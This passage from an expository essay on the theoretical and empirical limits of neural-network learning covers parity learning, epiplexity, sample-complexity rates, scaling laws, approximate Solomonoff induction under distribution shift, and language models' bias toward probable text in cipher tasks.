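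Both limits depend on the learner receiving only imprecise averages. In a batch of *b* examples, each one contributes 1/b of the average, so precise enough arithmetic preserves information about single examples. Abbe and colleagues calculated that if the computer rounds gradients to about one part in 1,000, suitably built networks trained on batches of fewer than 125 examples can imitate any method that learns from examples. With batches much larger than a million, no network can do more than a statistical query learner. The theorems do not determine what happens between these sizes. Engineers often train with only a few bits of precision, which makes the statistical query limit more relevant to large batches.

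### How ordinary networks learn small parities

Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities with two to four relevant positions out of 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 network designs and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. With a suitable learning rate, every combination reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. With most designs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

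This is not a random search that eventually finds the answer by luck. A random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million training runs did. The time a network took depended mainly on its starting weights, and hardly at all on which examples it saw. Measurements of the weights also showed steady change while accuracy was flat.

The reason for this hidden progress is easiest to see with each bit written as +1 or −1, so that the label is the product of the *k* relevant bits. Consider a ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient for weight *i* is, apart from its sign, the average of

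(label) × xᵢ

over all inputs, counting those with a negative sum as zero. If bit *i* is relevant, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. Whether the inputs have a positive sum is more strongly correlated with products of fewer bits, so the gradients for the relevant weights are slightly larger. Over many steps, training amplifies the difference.

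The difference shrinks quickly as strings get longer, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1), where n is the length of the string and k is the number of bits in the parity. Doubling the length multiplies the number of examples by about 8 for a parity of 4 bits and by about 512 for a parity of 10 bits. With linear algebra, the number only doubles.

The proof covers networks with special starting weights and very large batches, but the experiments also succeeded with ordinary random weights and one example at a time. On longer strings, training time grew faster than expected from the small cases. The results show that gradient descent can find a pattern without visible progress during training, but only when the pattern involves few bits.

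### A network built to learn whatever is learnable

Abbe and Sandon also proved a positive result that seems to support the strongest claims for neural networks. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then some network of polynomial size reaches almost the same accuracy when SGD trains it on one example at a time. The network can be built without knowing which function in the class it will have to learn. Parities are one such class, even though gradient descent on the full average fails on them.

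The network is a computer, and SGD writes to its memory. Most of the weights form circuits that carry out the learning algorithm. The activation function is flat at the values these circuits use, so their gradients are zero and training leaves them almost unchanged. Other weights act as memory cells. The circuits control which cells have a gradient, so each example changes the weights that record it. After the last example, the circuits read the stored data, run the algorithm (linear algebra for parities) and output a prediction. The same design can run a more general procedure that learns anything learnable within a chosen limit on time and data.

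The theorem does not describe ordinary networks, which start with random weights, and nobody has shown that training would turn random weights into such a computer. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable". The activation function is not one that engineers use, and the learning rate is so high that training keeps overshooting. Running the algorithm directly would be much more efficient. Abbe and Sandon sketch a version with more normal settings, but it also depends on carefully chosen starting weights.

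The proof shows that nothing inherent in SGD prevents it from learning parities or anything else that is efficiently learnable. But the designer builds a learning algorithm into the network, and SGD only supplies it with data, so the claim that a network will discover the algorithm by itself needs other evidence.

### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity takes account of the cost of computation, so neither can distinguish a pattern that a learner could use from one it could never find. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, to make this distinction. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can calculate probabilities for the data, and generate samples, within T steps. They choose the program that minimises

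|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X).

The first term is the program's length in bits and the second is its log loss on the data. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the chosen program, and the time-bounded entropy is that program's log loss.

A million fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy, because no program predicts them better than a very short one that gives heads and tails equal probability. A million alternating 0s and 1s have little of either. For the two hidden coins, the epiplexity would be the length of a short program that tracks *b*, and the entropy would be at least 680,000 bits.

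Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed has time-bounded entropy nearly as large as its length in bits, while its epiplexity stays close to a constant. By their measure, the output is therefore noise, as it would have to be for any efficient learner, even though its ordinary entropy is no larger than the length of the seed.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss at each training step exceeds the final loss. The total is small for pure noise, where the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, where it falls at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time. The second method calculates how many bits it would take to describe the training of a copy of the network. The simpler method is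 not rigorous and usually gives figures several times higher, but the two mostly rank data in a similar order.

### Experiments with epiplexity

The clearest experiment trained neural networks to predict cellular automata. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. Each network was given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps.

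| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quick, then complete | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

Program length alone does not determine whether a network can learn a signal. The programs for the three rules are almost the same length, but after 48 steps Rule 30's output was effectively noise to these networks.

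In another experiment with rule 30, the networks had to predict a row of 32 cells after only four steps, with *h* of the starting cells hidden. The loss fell to *h* bits, the best possible result, but the computation required grew exponentially with *h*. Estimated epiplexity also rose with *h*, because the networks had to infer the hidden cells as well as apply the rule, while the program that generated the data only had to apply the rule. Finzi and colleagues compare this to Sutskever's remark about murder mysteries. To predict the murderer's name, a model has to work out the solution from the clues, but the author could choose the murderer first.

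More computation can also reduce the measured structure. With rule 54, networks that predicted the final row directly had to learn about larger patterns that move and collide, and their epiplexity at first rose with computation. With enough computation, networks that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. A network with too little computation may therefore predict well using a more complicated description than the true one.

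The order of the data also matters. The researchers trained networks on chess games recorded either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks trained on the second order were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and better at judging which side was ahead.

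Finzi and colleagues also compared text, records of chess games and small computer-generated images. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by the chess games and then the images, in which more than 99 per cent of the information was unpredictable detail. They suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. This is plausible, but they compared few kinds of data, and the estimate for images depends considerably on how the images are divided into symbols. They stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a network learns will be useful for a particular task.

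For parities, the definition and these estimates can give different results. If the parity uses a fixed set of 10 positions out of 50, a short, fast program that contains the set predicts every label, so with enough examples the labels are pure structure under the definition. But they would look like pure noise in an estimate from a network that failed to learn the parity. The theorem about pseudorandom generators avoids this problem because it treats the seed as random, so no fixed program can contain it. With real data, a low estimate could mean that there is little structure to learn or that gradient descent did not find it.

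## How finite data and the training distribution limit a learner

Even when a signal has a findable pattern, a network can also do badly on it if it was trained on too few relevant examples. The training set may be too small for the number of quantities the signal depends on, or it may be very large but contain almost nothing like the case at hand.

### Smooth functions of many inputs

Suppose a learner has to estimate a function of *d* inputs everywhere from *n* noisy measurements. A simple method estimates the value at a point by fitting a straight line, or a flat sheet if there are several inputs, to the measurements within a distance *h*. Because the function curves, the fit misses it by an amount proportional to h², which adds a squared error proportional to h⁴. The number of measurements within that distance is proportional to n × h^d, and averaging over them leaves a squared error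 from the noise of about 1/(n × h^d). Increasing *h* therefore increases the error from curvature and reduces the error from noise. The total is smallest when the two are about equal, and this minimum falls as n^(−4/(4+d)) as *n* grows.

Mathematicians say that a function has smoothness *s* if its first *s* derivatives exist and stay within fixed limits. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the best error rate any method can guarantee for such functions is

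mean squared error ∝ n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The method with flat sheets achieves this for s = 2. No method can do better for the whole class, because a function of smoothness *s* may have a bump of width *h* and height h^s anywhere. If *h* is small, too few examples fall on the bump to distinguish it from noise.

With s = 2, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many examples for a function of one input, 11 times as many for ten inputs, and 67 million times as many for a hundred. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. In the bump construction for neural networks, a version of it affected the number of units, which a better design can sometimes reduce. Stone's limit applies to every learner because it concerns how many examples are needed.

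Worst-case bounds on learning describe the hardest functions in a class, almost all of which have no short description. If a short program generates the data, however, the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor stays below a fixed limit. Its average squared error over n predictions therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n, regardless of the number of input variables.

### Low-dimensional data and reusable parts

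Halving the error in learning a typical smooth function of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale picture would take about 2 × 10⁵⁹ times as many examples. Yet networks learn to read handwritten digits in pictures of this size from 60,000 examples, so that task must be far easier than learning a typical smooth function.

One reason is that pictures fill very little of the space of possible pixel values. The program that draws discs produces 784 numbers per picture, but only the disc's size and brightness vary, so all its pictures lie on a two-dimensional surface. The number of examples within a distance *h* of a given picture is then proportional to n × h², so the earlier calculation gives the rate for two inputs, and halving the error takes 2.8 times as many examples. The learner can work without locating the surface, because it only has to find nearby examples. A little noise in the pixels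 doesn't matter as long as *h* is much larger than the noise. Real handwriting varies in more than two ways, but in far fewer than 784.

Another reason is that a complicated function may consist of simple parts. Suppose a function of 128 inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one number is left. It consists of 127 two-input functions. A learner that treats it as an arbitrary smooth function needs 8.6 billion times as many examples to halve the error, while one that learns the parts needs about 2.8 times as many. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that the error of deep ReLU networks can fall with more examples at nearly the rate set by the hardest part. Reusing a part helps further, since each picture gives a convolutional network many chances to learn the same small pattern.

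Schmidt-Hieber's theorem applies to the network that best fits the data within a limit on the number of non-zero weights, and gradient descent may not find that network. For example, the parity of ten bits can be computed by a chain of nine two-bit functions, yet ordinary networks need an enormous number of examples to learn parity on long strings.

### What scaling laws reveal about the data

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the log loss of language models fell roughly as n^(−0.095), where *n* is the number of training tokens. Ten times as much text reduced the loss by about 20 per cent, and halving it would take about 1,500 times as much. Stone's formula gives the same exponent for a function with smoothness s = 2 on a surface of about 38 dimensions. A language model's input can be thousands of tokens long, so for the formula to apply, text would have to lie near a surface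 with far fewer dimensions than its length suggests, consistent with the earlier argument about surfaces.

This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody knows the value of *s* for text. With *s* = 1, the same exponent would imply about 19 dimensions. Any exponent below 1 fits some combination of smoothness and dimension, so testing the theory requires an independent measurement of at least one of them.

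Marcus Hutter's 2021 toy model also produces a power law, but without relying on a surface. The data consist of separate facts, and the learner knows each fact perfectly after seeing it once. If the *k*-th most common fact has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the chance that the next fact is new to the learner after *n* observations falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). An exponent of 0.095 requires *a* to be about 0.105. Facts would then become rarer at nearly the same rate as words in ordinary text, where the *k*-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k.

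The two explanations predict similar loss curves but different errors. A learner fitting a smooth surface is slightly wrong almost everywhere, while a learner in Hutter's model is exactly right about common facts and ignorant of rare ones. Text probably has some of both kinds of structure, and a falling average loss does not show how much of each.

A scaling law also assumes a fixed source of data, and a better source can shift the whole curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public text collections from each of those years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because the loss is not comparable between networks trained on different text. With a budget of 10¹⁹ calculations, the newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor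 of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

If the two factors multiply, the computation needed fell 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI estimates that the decline is several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Patel and Han used small models and public methods, which may explain their lower figure.

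### The faster fall of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of how well the company's models predict unseen data (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better compressors, or equivalently better predictors, on very large datasets. His measure is log-perplexity, the average log loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It uses natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

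Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures on log-perplexity for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

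Standard scaling laws are power laws, which suggest that if a company multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, its loss will fall by slightly less each year than the year before. But these laws hold only for a fixed method and a fixed kind of data, and OpenAI was free to change both. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which would show whether the company improved on the older curves or moved along them faster.

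gw (2026) proposes an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. This explanation fits the earlier part of the record, in which the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

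*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also raises doubts about the measurement: the sample is small, OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact. The post describes an artefact as unlikely. A change of tokeniser in 2024 could not explain a turn in 2026.

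The choice of test matters for the claim that neural networks can learn any signal. A network can get better at predicting OpenAI's code because it has become a better learner in general or because its training data contain more code of that kind. Raschka mentions that companies adjust the proportion of code in their training data. The accelerating improvement on OpenAI's code shows rapid progress on one kind of signal, but a single curve cannot separate these two causes.

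### Small average errors and large rare ones

The same ambiguity affects networks that learn a mixture of sources. With perfect training, such a network would match the ideal Bayesian mixture, but real training only approximates it. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds when the match is only approximate.

Suppose each training sequence comes from a randomly drawn source, and the network's average total log loss per sequence exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η bits. Li and Teng measure the network's error on a source by summing the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities over every possible symbol at every position. When each source μ is weighted by its probability *w* of being drawn, the network's average error exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 for η = 0.01.

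For a single source, the limit on the total squared error is

[e ln 2 / (e − 1)] × (log₂ 1/w + η/w), or about 1.1 × (log₂ 1/w + η/w).

The bound for the exact mixture contains only the logarithmic term, so its total is at most 7 for a source of weight 2^−10 and 21 for one of weight 2^−30. With η = 0.01, the network's limits for the same sources are about 22 and about 12 million.

Some predictors do come that close to the limit. For example, a source of weight 2^−30 might always begin with the same long password and then alternate between 0 and 1. If no other source in the mixture is likely to begin with the password, the mixture gives the password a probability of about 2^−30. Once the password has appeared, the ideal mixture puts nearly all its weight on this source and predicts the rest almost perfectly.

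Now change the ideal predictor so that, for the 10.7 million symbols after the password, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Each changed prediction costs at most 1 bit, and the network needs it in only one sequence in about a billion, so the average loss rises by at most

10.7 million × 2^−30 = 0.01 bits.

When the data come from the source itself, the predictor now treats 10.7 million alternating symbols as coin tosses. Each adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 5.4 million. Li and Teng prove that in Solomonoff's mixture infinitely many sources allow extra error of this order, which grows as η × 2^K(μ), where K(μ) is the complexity of the source. Each additional bit of complexity doubles the possible extra error but adds only a constant to the error of the exact mixture.

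The altered predictor is artificial. A real network uses the same weights for many sources, so if it has learned to continue an alternating sequence elsewhere, it will probably do so after the password too. The construction proves that such failures are possible despite a low average loss, but it doesn't show how common they are.

On the other hand, an η of 0.01 bits is optimistic, because η covers an entire sequence. A network that lost 0.01 bits on each of 1,000 symbols would have an η of 10. For a source of weight 2^−10, which makes up about a thousandth of the training data, the limit on squared error would then be about 11,000. The squared error over 1,000 symbols can never exceed 2,000, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about how well the network predicts that source.

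### When the mixture changes

Li and Teng's distribution-shift theorem covers the range between the average and the single source. Suppose that in use no source is more than C times as common as it was in training. The network's average squared error is then at most that of the ideal mixture for the new proportions plus

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

With η = 0.01, this gives the following limits on the extra error.

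| C | Extra squared error, at most |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,600 |

Moderate changes in the mixture therefore do limited harm to a well-trained network. The theorem also suggests a remedy for rare cases. If a family of tasks makes up one millionth of the training data and a user cares only about that family, C is a million. If engineers raise its share to 1 per cent, C falls to 100 and the limit drops from 7,600 to 8.9, provided that the retrained network comes equally close to the new mixture. C depends on the family's total weight, so no single task in it has to be common. The guarantee covers only the average over the family, so the network can still do badly on individual tasks.

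The theorem implies that the choice of universal machine can matter more for an approximate predictor than for the exact Solomonoff predictor. With a compiler of *c* bits, using the wrong machine adds at most about *c* bits to the exact predictor's loss. For an approximate predictor, changing the machine can multiply η by as much as 4^c, which is about a million for a compiler of only 10 bits.

Li and Teng also consider networks trained on a limited number of sequences, *m*. Part of the average error comes from the network's design and from imperfect training. The part that comes from having too few sequences shrinks exponentially as *m* grows, which is eventually faster than Stone's power law. But the constants depend on the mixture and on the length of the sequences, and there are 2^1,000 binary sequences of 1,000 symbols, so the exponential decline may begin only at values of *m* that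 nobody could reach. For log loss there may be no useful limit on the error, because a network that gives zero probability to an event absent from its training data has an infinite loss when that event occurs.

If a source never occurred in training, no finite C describes the change, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Functions outside the training mixture

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on about a billion sequences of inputs and outputs. A single function produced all the outputs in a sequence, and the network had to predict that function's output for a new input from the earlier examples.

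One network was trained on a mix of functions, half of which were weighted sums of all 20 inputs and half of which used only two inputs. It learned to tell the two kinds apart. After 16 examples, it did about as well on each kind as a network trained only on that kind, and those specialised networks were close to the theoretical optimum. A network trained on only one kind did badly on the other.

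The researchers then trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves of a single input. It continued either kind well. When the examples came from the sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated, but erratic and largely unrelated to the examples if both mattered. Most of the waves in training had frequencies around 1. The network handled fairly uncommon frequencies but failed on those below 0.01 or above 5, which appeared in fewer than about 100 of the billion training sequences.

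An exact Bayesian mixture of lines and waves would also have failed on sums of the two, because it gives them a prior probability of zero. The network's failure is therefore evidence that it learned only the mixture it was trained on, without learning anything broader, such as that two patterns can be added. It doesn't indicate poor training. Solomonoff's mixture would have succeeded, because a program for the sum is only slightly longer than the programs for its parts.

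Other experiments with the same set-up found more flexibility. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context? (2022)* reports that transformers trained on linear functions still learned from examples when the inputs differed from those in training, and when the final input differed from the examples before it. Yadlowsky and colleagues cite evidence that a network can learn new linear functions only after training on a sufficiently diverse set of them. Both results concern new functions from a familiar family, which are an easier test than functions from a new family. The networks were tiny by current standards and were not trained on language, so the results do not show how a frontier model would handle the sum of a line and a wave.

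### Answers that are improbable as text

Language models can be less accurate when the correct answer is improbable text, even if the task is mechanical. In a shift cipher, each letter stands for the letter a fixed number of places away in the alphabet, so the same steps decode any message, likely or not. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the scores were 97 and 53 per cent respectively.

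How common the task was also mattered. A shift of 13 places is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when it was 12, GPT-4 turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models (2025)* summarises the explanation, which uses Bayes' rule. An answer's credibility is its prior probability as text multiplied by how well it accounts for the coded message. If the model could decode perfectly, every wrong answer would have zero credibility, however high its prior. But if the decoding is imprecise, the right sentence might account for the message only 1,000 times as well as a wrong one. A wrong sentence that is 10,000 times as common would then be ten times as credible. The same preference for probable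 text helps when the input is ambiguous or contains typing errors.

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found a smaller version of the same effect in OpenAI's o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed, but it reappeared on harder versions. For example, o1 did equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the messages were probable, but worse with 12 when they were improbable. Sometimes a rare task differed from the common one mainly in the number of tokens o1 used. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for first letters, but used far more tokens.

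Later tests gave more uneven results. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks (2025)* reports that, with a shift of 12, GPT-4o encoded or decoded at most 36 per cent of natural text correctly, and Llama 3.1, a small open model, none of it. *CipherBank (2025)* reports that every model tested made many errors in names when decrypting two other ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a preference for probable text helps little with them.

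Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured the preference directly in three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. They gave each model random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Since a random string contains no message, all 26 shifts are equally plausible, and an unbiased model would give each a probability of about 4 per cent. All three models gave some shifts clearly higher probabilities than others, and the most probable shifts differed between models. The experiment shows that the preference exists in these models, which are far less capable than frontier models. It doesn't show that the preference causes mistakes, because no answer was wrong.

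The percentages from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. Frontier models of 2026 reason for much longer and can run programs, and a few lines of code can solve a shift cipher. In the two studies by McCoy and colleagues, a better model made fewer errors but still made most of them on improbable answers, and this pattern may last.

### Can new cases become familiar ones?

People who expect neural networks to overcome these limits argue, with good reason, that training data now cover so much that few cases are entirely new. They add that a model can break an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps and use a program for work that must be exact.

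Broader training data help most when engineers choose them to cover rare and important cases. In Hutter's toy model with an exponent of 0.095, ten times as much data from the same source reduces what the learner misses by about a fifth. The distribution-shift theorem suggests that targeted data help much more, but engineers first have to know which cases to target. Training on the outputs of random programs can teach general patterns without that knowledge, but it doesn't supply contingent information, such as the vocabulary of a particular language.

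Longer reasoning works for the same reason that functions made of simple parts need fewer examples. A shift cipher can encode countless messages, but a model that decodes one letter at a time needs only 26 replacements for a given shift, so it can decode even an improbable message through ordinary steps. Errors still add up. If the model gets each letter right 99 per cent of the time, it decodes a 50-letter message perfectly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent if its accuracy on each letter is 99.9 per cent.

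Pretraining loss does not capture this kind of improvement. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, a successor of o1, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) describes this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Reinforcement learning has its own training distribution, so it should help most with problems that resemble its exercises. Still, a method such as "work through the message letter by letter" applies to far more messages than any training set contains.

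When a model uses a tool for a step, the probability of the text no longer affects that step. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting models run Python code, and a correct program for decoding a shift cipher handles a string of random words as reliably as a proverb. The model still has to write the right program. If it does not know the shift, it can try all 25 and keep the result that reads like English, and here its bias toward probable text helps. If the message is a list of random letters, all the results look equally meaningless, so neither the program nor the model can identify the right one.

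The reply is therefore strong for problems that a model can divide into steps it has learned, including many that look new. It fails when a signal depends on a fact the model has never been given and cannot look up. For example, if a signal begins with an unknown password, the model can learn the password only by reading it.
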